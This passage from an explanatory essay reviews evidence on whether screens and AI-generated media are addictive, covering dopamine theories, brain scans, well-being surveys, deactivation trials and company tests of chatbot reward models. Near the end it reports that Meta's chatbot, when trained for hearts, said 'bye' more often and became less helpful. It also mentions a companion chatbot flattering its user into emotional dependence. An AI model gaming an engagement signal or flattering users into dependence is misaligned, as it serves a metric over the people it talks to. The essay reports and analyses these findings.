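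Robinson and Berridge's explanation is sensitization. Repeated bursts of drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This can last for months or years after the person stops, which would explain why someone who is no longer in withdrawal may still relapse on passing a place where they used to take the drug. Craving also depends on context. Smokers who work as flight attendants typically don't crave a cigarette in the middle of a long flight, but they start to as landing approaches.

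This nearly reverses the popular story about worn-out receptors. Lembke argues that heavy users get less and less dopamine from similar rewards and keep watching to make up for it, whereas Robinson and Berridge argue that these users' dopamine systems overreact to cues. Robinson and Berridge accept that some studies find fewer dopamine receptors in people with addictions, but note that others do not, and that heavy drug use might have caused the reduction. Some of the studies that find fewer receptors also find unusually strong responses to drug cues in the same people.

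The two accounts predict different experiences for Tomasz, the hypothetical user who keeps reinstalling his companion chatbot. If his receptors have worn out, he should find most of life dull and need longer sessions for the same effect. If he has become sensitized, he might enjoy his dinner as much as ever but feel a sudden pull when his phone lights up. Researchers can tell these apart by asking about wanting and liking separately, as at least one randomized trial of chatbots has done.

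### Gambling as the test case

Robinson and Berridge's sensitization theory leaves more room than Redish's model for compulsion without a drug. Redish's model requires a chemical surge that learning can't cancel, which a video can't supply. Sensitization requires only that the response to a cue keeps growing, and drugs may not be the only cause of that.

Some evidence shows that almost anything can become a target of wanting. Researchers stimulated rats' amygdala, a region that influences the dopamine system, while the rats briefly touched a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to it and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. They showed no sign of enjoying the shocks.

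A similar effect occurs in patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Some of their medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or Internet use. These are ordinary activities, but a drug caused the compulsion, just as direct stimulation did in the rats.

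Gambling by people who take no such medicine is a better test, because gambling delivers no drug. Psychiatrists recognize gambling disorder, and Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which gambling cues set off stronger responses in the reward systems of compulsive gamblers than in those of other people. They now believe that some vulnerable people can become sensitized through the activity itself. But they first proposed the theory for drugs, and extended it only as brain-imaging studies accumulated. The compulsive gamblers may also have responded strongly to such cues before they ever gambled.

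Uncertainty might be what makes gambling work this way. Rats approach and handle a cue that predicts food half the time more eagerly than one that predicts it every time. The simple learning rule predicts the opposite, because if the food is worth 10, the reliable cue has a value of 10 and the unreliable one only 5. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reports that this extra attraction can persist after the uncertainty is gone. It also reports that uncertain cues capture people's attention more strongly, even when this makes people worse at their task.

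They think this pull evolved because it is useful. An animal that keeps investigating an unreliable food source may learn when to find food there. On that view, gambling exploits a normal tendency to explore, and a feed in which the next clip might be wonderful or dull could do the same.

The analogy with gambling has limits. Gamblers can lose their savings and may keep betting to win them back, whereas someone who sees a dull clip loses a few seconds. Generated content might increase or reduce uncertainty about the next clip. A system that reliably produced what a user liked would resemble the cue that always brings food, but one trained on watch time might learn to leave in some dull clips if these kept people swiping. Gambling shows that compulsion is possible without a drug, so the absence of a drug doesn't rule out compulsive use of generated media. But gambling research can't establish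 whether a particular product causes it.

### The dispute over prediction error

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) also directly challenge the theory that dopamine signals a prediction error. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, they argue that animals learn by looking backward. When something important happens, such as the arrival of food, the animal checks which events came before it more often than chance would predict. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They call their model ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

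The two theories make the same predictions for most of the classic experiments, so the team designed 11 tests for which the predictions differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should be largest at the start, when the sugar is a complete surprise, and then shrink a little. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse and leveled off at a high value. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't seem to need time to learn that they liked sugar.

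In other tests, mice heard a sound and received sugar three seconds later. Their dopamine response to the sound appeared long before they began licking in anticipation, although on the standard theory the two should develop together. After the researchers stopped delivering the sugar, the mice stopped licking, but the sound still produced a dopamine response. That would be easy to explain if the brain keeps a record of what used to come before a reward.

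Defenders of the older theory have replied with their own experiments. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a researcher who favors the older theory, argues that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of that theory, and that more elaborate versions can explain some of their data. The researcher's own group had put mice in a virtual corridor with a reward at the end and "teleported" them along it. Dopamine rose when they moved a mouse closer to the reward and fell when they moved it back, as it should if dopamine tracks changes in expected value. The essay argues that ANCCR does not reproduce this result, but Jeong and colleagues say it does.

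An October 2025 preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, described in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), gave more support to the prediction-error account. When the researchers stimulated a type of neuron that connects to dopamine neurons in mice, the dopamine neurons fired in a burst and then fell quiet. In effect, they subtracted what had just happened from what was happening now, which is roughly the calculation a prediction error requires. This occurred even in untrained mice. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, called the study valuable but said it didn't "totally rule out" his model. Uchida also says that prediction error doesn't fully explain how the brain learns from rewards.

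The older theory still seems better supported, mainly because it explains the teleport results and the larger dips when a more likely reward fails to arrive. But it can't explain everything. Heck and colleagues describe rats that learn equally well that a lever predicts food but react to it differently. Some rush to the lever and gnaw it, while others go to the food dish. The dopamine response moves from the food to the lever in the first group, as the theory predicts, but stays with the food in the second. Some researchers have tried to reconcile prediction error with wanting by suggesting that the error signal makes a cue attractive, but only in animals that rely on a particular kind of learning.

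For media, the dispute matters most to people who treat lasting dopamine release as a sign of hijacking. In Redish's model, a dopamine response that never fades distinguishes drugs from other rewards. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the response to plain sugar water grew and then stayed high. If their result holds up, a clip could still trigger dopamine release after hundreds of viewings in someone who can put the phone down whenever they like.

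### Scans of gamers

The claim that games release as much dopamine as drugs largely traces back to a study of eight men, *Evidence for striatal dopamine release during a video game*. Koepp, Gunn and colleagues (1998) injected the men with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors, and measured its binding with a PET scanner. Released dopamine occupies some of these receptors and leaves fewer for the tracer, so a fall in binding suggests a rise in dopamine.

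Each man had two scans. In one, he steered a tank around a battlefield, collecting flags and destroying enemy tanks, and earned £7 for each level he completed. In the other, he looked at a blank screen. In the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, binding was 13% lower on average during the game. Experiments on other primates suggested that each 1% fall reflects at least an 8% rise in dopamine, so Koepp and colleagues inferred that dopamine had at least doubled. The men who reached the highest levels showed the largest falls.

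This result was important because it was apparently the first demonstration that an activity, rather than a drug, releases dopamine in the human brain. But the study was very small and its results varied widely, with individual changes ranging from a 42% fall to an 8% rise.

The paper also compares the 13% with earlier drug studies, in which injected amphetamine reduced binding by 16% and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 23%. This is probably the source of the comparison between games and drugs, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The drug figures cover the whole striatum, while the 13% comes from the part that responded most to the game. The average fall across all four regions that Koepp and colleagues measured was about 10%. The drug studies also involved different people.

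Comparing the game with a blank screen makes the result harder to interpret, because the men playing were also moving a hand, concentrating, learning a skill and earning money, and any of these might have released dopamine. Koepp and colleagues linked release in the upper part of the striatum to coordinating movement. In *Striatal dopamine release during unrewarded motor task in human volunteers*, people performed a finger exercise for no reward and the scans again suggested dopamine release in parts of the striatum, so such release doesn't by itself show that an activity is addictive.

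*Increased striatal dopamine release in Parkinsonian patients with pathological gambling* later compared brain scans of Parkinson's patients with and without a gambling problem, taken while they gambled. Binding in the ventral striatum fell by 13.9% in those with a problem and by 8.1% in those without one. The difference fits Robinson and Berridge's theory, but both groups appeared to release dopamine, so release by itself didn't distinguish them. All the patients had taken medicines that act on dopamine, which makes the result harder to apply to other people.

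### Scans of short-video viewers

The best-known imaging study of TikTok appeared in 2021. According to *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, Su, Zhou and colleagues scanned 30 users with an average age of about 24 while they watched videos the app had recommended to them and videos it recommends to new users, none of which they had seen before. Personalized videos produced more activity than new-user videos in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions often active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. They also produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons have their cell bodies.

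The study is relevant to the tailoring argument because it compares personalized with unpersonalized clips in the same people. It suggests that personalization affects brain activity, which is unsurprising if users care what they watch. But the scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds and can't show whether any dopamine was released. The design also can't separate the effect of algorithmic selection from the effect of interesting content, so a video well chosen by a friend might have produced the same activity.

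A second team also scanned people watching clips that TikTok had suggested for them and clips assembled at random. *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* reports that the suggested clips activated many regions compared with rest, including areas involved in vision and attention. The random clips activated similar areas. Comparing a brain watching TikTok with a brain at rest may therefore mostly show the effect of watching any video.

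Headlines can also suggest more than a study found. Setionago's July 2026 article, *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds*, reported that regions involved in self-control became less active while people watched short videos they liked. According to ThePrint, the researchers warned against reading this as a failure of control. They thought it more likely that passive viewing gives those regions little conflict to resolve, in which case the lower activity would not be evidence of compulsion.

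*Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent summary, covering 42 studies of short videos and people aged 25 or under. Heavy viewing was associated with poorer attention, more anxiety and more symptoms of addiction. But 88% of the studies collected their data at a single point in time, and none used logs of what people watched. On a standard scale for the certainty of evidence, the reviewers rated 12 studies as low and the other 30 as very low.

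Only two of the 42 studies measured the brain, and neither measured dopamine. One recorded the brain waves of 29 Austrian students as they watched for a rare white circle among triangles. The 14 who said they watched short videos for more than four hours a day had a weaker response to the circle than the 15 lighter users, which may mean they paid less attention to it. The other study scanned the brains of 111 Chinese students and found that higher scores on a short-video addiction questionnaire were correlated with differences in the volume of some brain regions.

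The Chinese study also linked those regions to 521 genes, but the researchers took the gene data from a reference atlas of the brain and never tested the students' own genes. Ebster and colleagues say that the gene findings should only be used to suggest hypotheses. Ebster also told DW that there was "insufficient evidence to conclusively claim" that short-video platforms cause extreme dopamine effects.

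### From reward activity to addiction

Even a perfect measurement of dopamine during a favorite video wouldn't show that the video was addictive or that the viewer was addicted. The brain's reward areas respond to food, friends and music as well as to cocaine, and the same activity occurs in many people who can stop without difficulty.

As with questionnaires for gaming disorder, a positive brain scan means little when the condition is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of viewers use an app compulsively, and that a favorite clip activates the reward system in 90% of them and in 80% of everyone else. A person with a positive scan would have about a 1.1% chance of being a compulsive user, compared with 1% before the scan.

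Brain activity would be more informative if it differed sharply between people who can and can't stop. The cue responses of compulsive gamblers come closest to this. For short videos, researchers don't agree on who the compulsive users are. Ebster and colleagues found 15 different questionnaires for problematic use or addiction. One study sorted people by viewing time alone, classing one to two hours a day as "mild" addiction and three or more as "severe". By that standard Ruth, who watches furniture-restoration clips for three hours a day and would choose to do so in advance, is severely addicted. Differences between her scan and a lighter viewer's could reflect her interest in furniture restoration rather than an inability to stop.

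A simple question about behavior can be more informative than a brain scan. In another study from the review, 249 middle-school students reported how long they used TikTok and how often their use conflicted with their own goals. Going to bed later than intended correlated at 0.53 with this failure of self-control but at only 0.28 with an ordinary measure of use, or about 28% of the variance against 8%. Some of the gap must come from overlap between the questions, since staying up too late is itself a failure of self-control. Still, the questions address whether people can stop when they mean to, which no scan of a reward area has yet measured.

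## How large the measured effects of screen use are

Many researchers have studied whether screen use leaves people worse off, either by comparing people's well-being with the time they spend on screens or by paying some of them to stop. These methods are more direct than scanning the brain's reward areas, which can't show whether a video feed leaves people worse off. Almost all of these studies concern content that people made. They find that the average harm is small, but researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

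### Running every defensible analysis

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to explain why researchers kept drawing opposite conclusions from the same surveys of teenagers. Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. One American survey has 13 usable questions about depression, happiness and self-esteem. Researchers could average any combination of them, which gives 8,191 possible measures of well-being before they choose how to measure technology use. Someone who tries a few dozen of these measures may well find one that gives a striking result.

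Orben and Przybylski's answer was to run every defensible analysis and report them all. The method, specification curve analysis, has four steps:

1. List every reasonable way to measure well-being, to measure technology use, and to adjust or not adjust for other differences, such as the mother's education.
2. Run one regression for each combination. Each gives a standardized coefficient, β. If β is −0.03, teenagers whose technology use is 1 SD above average have well-being 0.03 SD below average.
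3. Sort the coefficients and take the median.
4. Repeat the exercise on 500 artificial datasets with the association removed, to see how often chance alone produces a median as large.

They applied this to three surveys of 355,358 adolescents, carried out between 2007 and 2016.

| Survey | Adolescents | Analyses run | Median β, all technology | Median β, social media only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 74,814 | 372 | −0.035 | Not asked separately |
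| Monitoring the Future (US) | 268,672 | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 11,872 | 20,004, out of about 604 million | −0.032 | −0.056 |

None of the artificial datasets gave a median as large as the real dataset's, so the association is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is tiny, and Orben concluded that it was probably too small to justify a change in policy.

The best-known figure from the study is that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. This is the median for the British survey, which was the highest of the three, so some analyses gave more. Time on social media explained 0.9% in the median British analysis. (Squaring −0.032 gives only 0.1%. The median of the squares can be higher because positive and negative coefficients no longer offset each other.)

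The study is also famous for comparing technology use with eating potatoes. In the Youth Risk survey, eating potatoes had a median association with well-being of −0.042, or 0.86 times the figure for technology use. The association for being bullied was more than four times as large as that for technology use. In the British survey, wearing glasses was more strongly associated with low well-being than technology use was.

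Eating potatoes presumably doesn't make teenagers unhappy, so the comparison shows how easily an association of this size can appear without any harm behind it. Phones could still be more harmful than potatoes, because a correlation of −0.04 could be entirely causal in one case and entirely spurious in the other. The technology figure is also an average that includes television. For electronic devices alone, it was −0.071, about 1.7 times the figure for potatoes.

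### The dispute over girls and social media

Jean Twenge, a psychologist whose earlier analysis of the American surveys had prompted Orben's, reran the calculations with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others. *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* reports that the same technique gave substantial links between social media and poor mental health, especially for girls. Her team reproduced the original results with the original settings, then separated social media from television and girls from boys, gave each well-being scale equal weight, and dropped some control variables. For girls, the median associations now ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, which corresponds to 1% to 6% of the variance. In the same data, binge drinking and hard drug use had weaker links with mental health.

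The association depended heavily on who rated the child's well-being. In half of Orben's British analyses, a parent or other caregiver did, and the median association was close to zero. When adolescents rated themselves, it was −0.046. The overall figure of −0.032 combines the two. Teenagers presumably know more about how they feel than their parents do, which supports Twenge's side. But Orben suggests that when the same person reports both screen use and well-being, something else about that person may produce the link. For example, a girl in a gloomy mood might overstate both how much she scrolls and how bad she feels.

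The control variables raise a similar problem. In the British survey, adjusting for a standard set of them, including how close the child was to their parents, shrank the median from −0.068 to −0.005. If social media causes arguments at home and the arguments cause distress, adjusting for closeness removes part of the real effect. But if a bad relationship with parents drives children both to social media and to distress, then without the adjustment, distress caused by the relationship is attributed to social media. We can't tell which is happening from a survey that people answer only once.

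Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same numbers. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 girls are heavy users. Of these, 40 (20%) are depressed, compared with 80 of the other 800 (10%). Heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, but the correlation is 0.12, so heavy use explains only 1.5% of the variance in depression. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that researchers who report only correlations obscure a risk concentrated among heavy users, and that combining different activities, outcomes and sexes makes the risk look smaller still.

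Orben's tables list social media separately, and the associations are still small, which partly addresses the criticism about blending. But the tables don't separate girls from boys, so they aren't evidence against Twenge's main finding. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) rejected a similar criticism of one of their later papers, saying they had not combined the results for different years as their critics claimed. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* notes that the two sides often find very similar correlations and disagree mainly about what those correlations mean.

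The disagreement among researchers has not narrowed in 2026. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, present seven lines of evidence, including surveys, company documents and experiments, and call the evidence of severe and widespread direct harm overwhelming. In the 2026 World Happiness Report, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, found that three prominent expert reports on the subject shared less than 1% of their sources and reached different conclusions.

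Twenge's team seems right that the original average hid a stronger association for girls. But that association doesn't establish that social media causes the distress. We need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a set time. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues published an influential one in 2020. They paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with people who stayed. Among 1,637 participants, leaving raised well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

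*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The control group got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five extra weeks. At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

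Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The average effect across both platforms is equivalent to 3.8% of people switching from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review the researchers cite.

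Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), which fits Twenge's findings about girls. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the four age and sex groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

The trial compared using Facebook or Instagram with whatever people did instead. Phone records showed that about three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. A person who swaps Instagram for TikTok may have exchanged one engagement-optimized feed for another, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of giving up such feeds altogether.

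Allcott and colleagues also used the trial to check the kind of evidence in the dispute between Orben and Twenge. They calculated what they would have found without random assignment, either by comparing heavier and lighter users or by following the same people over time. These estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Blocking the internet on phones

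*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 467 American and Canadian iPhone users. Half agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, and the others did the same afterwards. Calls and texts still worked, and people could go online with a computer. Daily phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes to 161.

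Castelo and colleagues measure effects in a different unit from the Facebook trials, so the sizes can't be compared directly. They report effects of 0.45 for well-being, 0.56 for mental health and 0.23 for sustained attention, and write that blocking Facebook has an effect only 20% as large as theirs. However, they divide the average change by how much the changes vary from person to person, whereas the Facebook trials divide by how much people differ from one another on the outcome itself. If most people improve by a similar amount, the first method gives a large number even when the improvement is small.

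In the first two weeks, well-being on a seven-point scale rose by 0.40 in the group that blocked the internet and by 0.09 in the group waiting to do so, a difference of 0.31. The standard errors imply a standard deviation (SD) of about 1.16 points, so the effect is roughly 0.27 SD. The same calculation for mental health gives around 0.39 SD.

| Trial | People analyzed | Time off | Improvement in well-being or mood |
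|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | About 0.09 SD |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 5 weeks more than controls | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 5 weeks more than controls | 0.041 SD |
| Mobile internet | About 300 | 2 weeks | About 0.27 SD |

That is still several times the effect of leaving Facebook. People spent more of the freed time seeing friends, exercising and being outdoors, which may explain part of the difference. Motivation may also explain part of it, since 83% of participants were fairly or very motivated to use their phones less. Even so, only about a quarter kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. A third of the sample dropped out before the end, and those who stayed had started with better mental health.

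People may not need to give up their smartphones entirely to feel better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which one group gave up their smartphones and another used them for an hour less a day. Both groups felt better than a control group, but four months later the benefits were greater for those who had only cut down.

### Everyone knows which group they are in

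Experiments that ask people to give up Instagram can't hide from them that they have done so, the way a drug trial uses a placebo to hide who is taking the drug. Many of these people will have read that Instagram is bad for them. They may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they think the researchers hope they will.

Even a slight bias would matter with effects this small. If expectations alone raised people's answers by 0.05 SD, they would account for most of the Facebook result and all of the Instagram one. The election trial reduced this risk by having the control group deactivate for a week, so that everyone felt they were in a study about leaving a platform. But the groups still knew how long they had been away, and one was due $125 more. Bias could also make the measured benefit too small, if people who miss an app exaggerate how unhappy they are without it.

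Castelo and colleagues paid both groups the same and acknowledge that expectations could have contributed to their results. Their best safeguard against this was an attention test in which people had to press a key when they saw a city but not when they saw a mountain. Accuracy improved while the internet was blocked, and people would find it harder to improve on such a test just by wanting to please the researchers. Castelo and colleagues also say that antidepressants have a smaller effect on depression, but this comparison is much weaker because antidepressant trials typically subtract the improvement that people show on a placebo, which this trial could not do.

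### The first results from age limits

Laws apply to a whole group of friends at once, so they might free teenagers from the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described. In principle, researchers could use such laws to test for this effect, which they can't do with these trials. Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

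Australia's law has so far removed too few teenagers from social media to be a good test. A study led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months after. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, some with fake accounts and others with accounts borrowed from friends or family. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. It rose among older teenagers, whom the law doesn't cover, so the law may have prevented a rise among the younger ones.

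These results measure use and don't include an effect on well-being in SD. Any such effect would be hard to find this early. If leaving social media improved a teenager's well-being by 0.1 SD and one in ten teenagers left because of the law, average well-being would rise by 0.01 SD, which is too small for a survey of 408 people to realistically detect. *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026) discusses a Stanford report that also covers only the first three months.

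*Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian findings suggesting that the age at which children start using social media may matter as much as restrictions on access. It also points to the role of parents and schools. However, parents who make a child wait may differ from other parents in many ways, so a link between starting later and good mental health wouldn't by itself show that waiting helped.

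### Addictive use and suicidal behavior

These studies all measure the effect of using a product or how much people use it. *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao et al., 2025) instead measured whether children used screens in an addictive way. The study followed 4,285 American children from an average age of 10. Two, three and four years later, the children answered questionnaires about addictive use of social media, phones and video games. The researchers then used a statistical model to group the children by how their scores changed.

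Nearly a third of the children had rising scores for social media or phones from about age 11. Compared with children whose social media scores stayed low, those whose scores rose were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behavior, and those whose scores reached a high peak were 2.39 times as likely. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behavior or the other mental-health outcomes.

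This is some of the best support for separating compulsive use from heavy use. It suggests that Ruth, who watches as much as she means to, has less to worry about than someone who watches for one hour and can't stop. But the researchers measured total screen time when the children were about 10, and addictive use when they were roughly 12 to 14, so total screen time may have failed to predict later problems simply because the measurement was out of date.

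Distress may also cause the addictive patterns. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children are already distressed at 11, and that 60% of them develop addictive use, compared with 15% of the other 800. Suppose also that suicidal behavior later occurs in 10% of the distressed children and 2% of the others, regardless of their screen use.

- The addictive-use group has 120 distressed children and 120 others. We would expect 12 + 2.4 = 14.4 cases, a rate of 6.0%.
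- The remaining group has 80 distressed children and 680 others. We would expect 8 + 13.6 = 21.6 cases, a rate of 2.8%.

Addictive use would appear to double the risk even though it had no effect. Researchers could remove this pattern by adjusting for the earlier distress if they could measure it perfectly, but a child may hide distress from a parent or an interviewer. A questionnaire that asks about using screens to escape problems can strengthen the pattern, because children with more problems will tend to score higher.

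Odgers (2024) argues that studies over time generally suggest that young people who already have mental-health problems use social media more or differently. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* sets out Haidt's opposing view that social pressure and addictive design draw some teenagers into heavy use, which then raises their risk of depression. The study of children that Scientific American described fits Haidt's view better, since rising use came before the depressive symptoms. Both could be true of the same child, who might start scrolling because she is unhappy, then find she can't stop and sleep worse.

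*Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*, published by Xiao's institution, Weill Cornell Medicine, states that the study doesn't prove that addictive use causes mental health problems. A doctor could still treat addictive use as a warning sign, because a child who can't put the phone down may need help whether the phone use is a cause or a symptom of those problems.

### What a small average can hide

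Suppose an app lowers well-being by a full standard deviation (SD) for 2% of its users and has no effect on the other 98%. The average loss across all users is 0.02 SD. A person with average well-being who loses a full SD falls to about the 16th percentile, which is a serious harm. If the app had a billion users, 20 million people would lose that much. Yet the average loss is only a third of the effect that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook.

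Even their trial would probably have missed harm confined to 2% of users. The margin of error for the Facebook estimate was about 0.03 SD on either side, so the trial couldn't reliably have distinguished an average effect of 0.02 SD from zero. A trial that included only the affected 2% could detect the harm with about 50 people in each group, but the researchers would first have to identify those users.

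The small average effects in these trials are good evidence against the idea that an ordinary social media feed makes the typical adult much less happy over a month or so. The upper end of the Facebook estimate's margin of error is about 0.09 SD. If using Facebook instead of the alternatives made nobody better off, at most about 9% of users could be losing a full SD from it.

The average effects are consistent with much more harm if some people benefit. For example, if 15% of users lost a full SD, 18% gained half of one, and the rest were unchanged, the average loss would be 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06 SD, almost exactly what the trial found.

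As in the phone experiment, compulsive users may be missing from these trials. Fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed the election study, and someone who can't imagine six weeks without Instagram would be unlikely to sign up. On a typical day, 15–20% of those paid to stay off the platform used it anyway. The published estimate describes people whom the payment persuaded to leave, so participants who accepted the offer but logged back in the next day contribute very little to it.

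Allcott and colleagues checked whether heavier users gained more from leaving and found no clear difference. That counts slightly against the view that harm is concentrated among heavy users, but they didn't separate out people who had tried and failed to cut down. Johannes, Masur and colleagues argue in *How should we investigate variation* that studies of how effects vary from person to person have been less informative than they could be. It would help if researchers named the vulnerable group before looking at the data, since otherwise they can always find some group that seems to have suffered.

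### Applying the results to generated content

A feed of generated clips like Vibes is the easiest to compare with these studies, because only the source of the clips changes. When people in the election trial replaced Instagram with other apps, their mood changed only slightly. Switching from human-made clips to generated ones might have a similarly small average effect, unless the generated clips are much harder to stop watching than anything on those apps.

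Whether these results apply to generated content also depends on why screens do harm. If the harm comes mainly from losing sleep and time with friends, as some phone-blocking results suggest, any content that takes up as many hours should be similarly harmful, whoever or whatever made it. If it comes mainly from comparing yourself with people you know, a feed of invented people might do less harm. A companion chatbot that flatters its user might also do less of that harm, but it could cause other problems, such as emotional dependence, that researchers running a Facebook trial have no reason to measure. Apart from one deactivation trial with ChatGPT users, researchers have mostly tested what happens when people leave social media or use their phones less.

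The data are also old. Orben's surveys end in 2016, before TikTok was widely available, and the large Facebook trial is from 2020. Feeds have changed since then, so the estimates may be out of date even for human-made content.

Facebook opened to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. A study that Allcott and colleagues cite used the staggered dates as a natural experiment and found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, a slightly larger effect than the 2020 trial found. A social product can evidently make people a little unhappier without an algorithm that ranks posts for engagement, so a trial that only removes a generated feed wouldn't show whether the optimization caused the harm.

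## Whether optimizing generated content increases its use

Companies can isolate the effect of optimization with A/B tests, and a few have published results for chatbots and generated ads. In these tests, optimization raised the metric the company had targeted, but that metric was often not time spent.

### Chai's longer conversations

The clearest evidence that optimizing generated content increases its use comes from Chai Research's 2023 tests, which compared its companion chatbot with and without a reward model. Irvine and colleagues counted the messages in each conversation, usually over 12 hours, and followed separate groups of new users for 30 days to see how many came back.

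The headline gains, up to 70% in conversation length and over 30% in retention, come from different versions of the system. In the 30-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models. One predicted whether the user would write back, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third predicted both.

| What the reward model predicted | Increase in conversation length | Increase in users active on day 30 |
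|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

The version that raised retention by 30% therefore lengthened conversations by only 17%. Elsewhere in the detailed results, the reward model alone lengthened conversations by at most about 51%. Choosing from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened them by roughly a further 14%. Compounding those gains would give about 71%, which may be the source of the 70% figure.

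The table also suggests that long conversations and return visits have partly different causes. Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as trying to keep people talking did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Among the reward models based on user ratings, one that steered away from one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by almost 10%, while one that aimed for the top rating of four stars had no clear effect. Much of Chai's gain may therefore have come from showing people fewer bad replies, which is a fairly benign reason for use to grow.

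The averages leave out the longest conversations. Of 531,044 conversations on Chai one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. A few conversations that long can greatly change an average, so Irvine and colleagues excluded every conversation over 100 messages. That is statistically reasonable, but we can't tell from the conversation lengths how the reward model affected the heaviest users, among whom compulsive use is probably most common.

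People who expect generated content to be addictive predict that a faster feedback loop will increase use, and Chai tested this too. Adding one second of delay to each reply shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds by about 6%. Reply speed evidently affects use, but less than the choice of reply did in most of these tests.

The chatbot was far weaker than current ones, and a reward model might add less when most drafts are already good. But Irvine and colleagues also tested their reward model on a second chatbot that already held longer conversations, and it helped about as much as it had with the first.

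### More hearts, more goodbyes

Meta's test of its own chatbot shows why a rise in an engagement signal needn't mean more use. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, then randomly assigned users to them. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Hearts are rare, so this was an increase from about 100 to about 128 per 100,000 replies.

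This version also said "bye" more often, in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%. People often give a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, and its score on a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to stay. When a user's share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. That correlation may not be causal. Even if it is, the test's increase in hearts of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't report time spent or retention for the three versions. With more goodbyes and fewer questions, conversations may well have become shorter.

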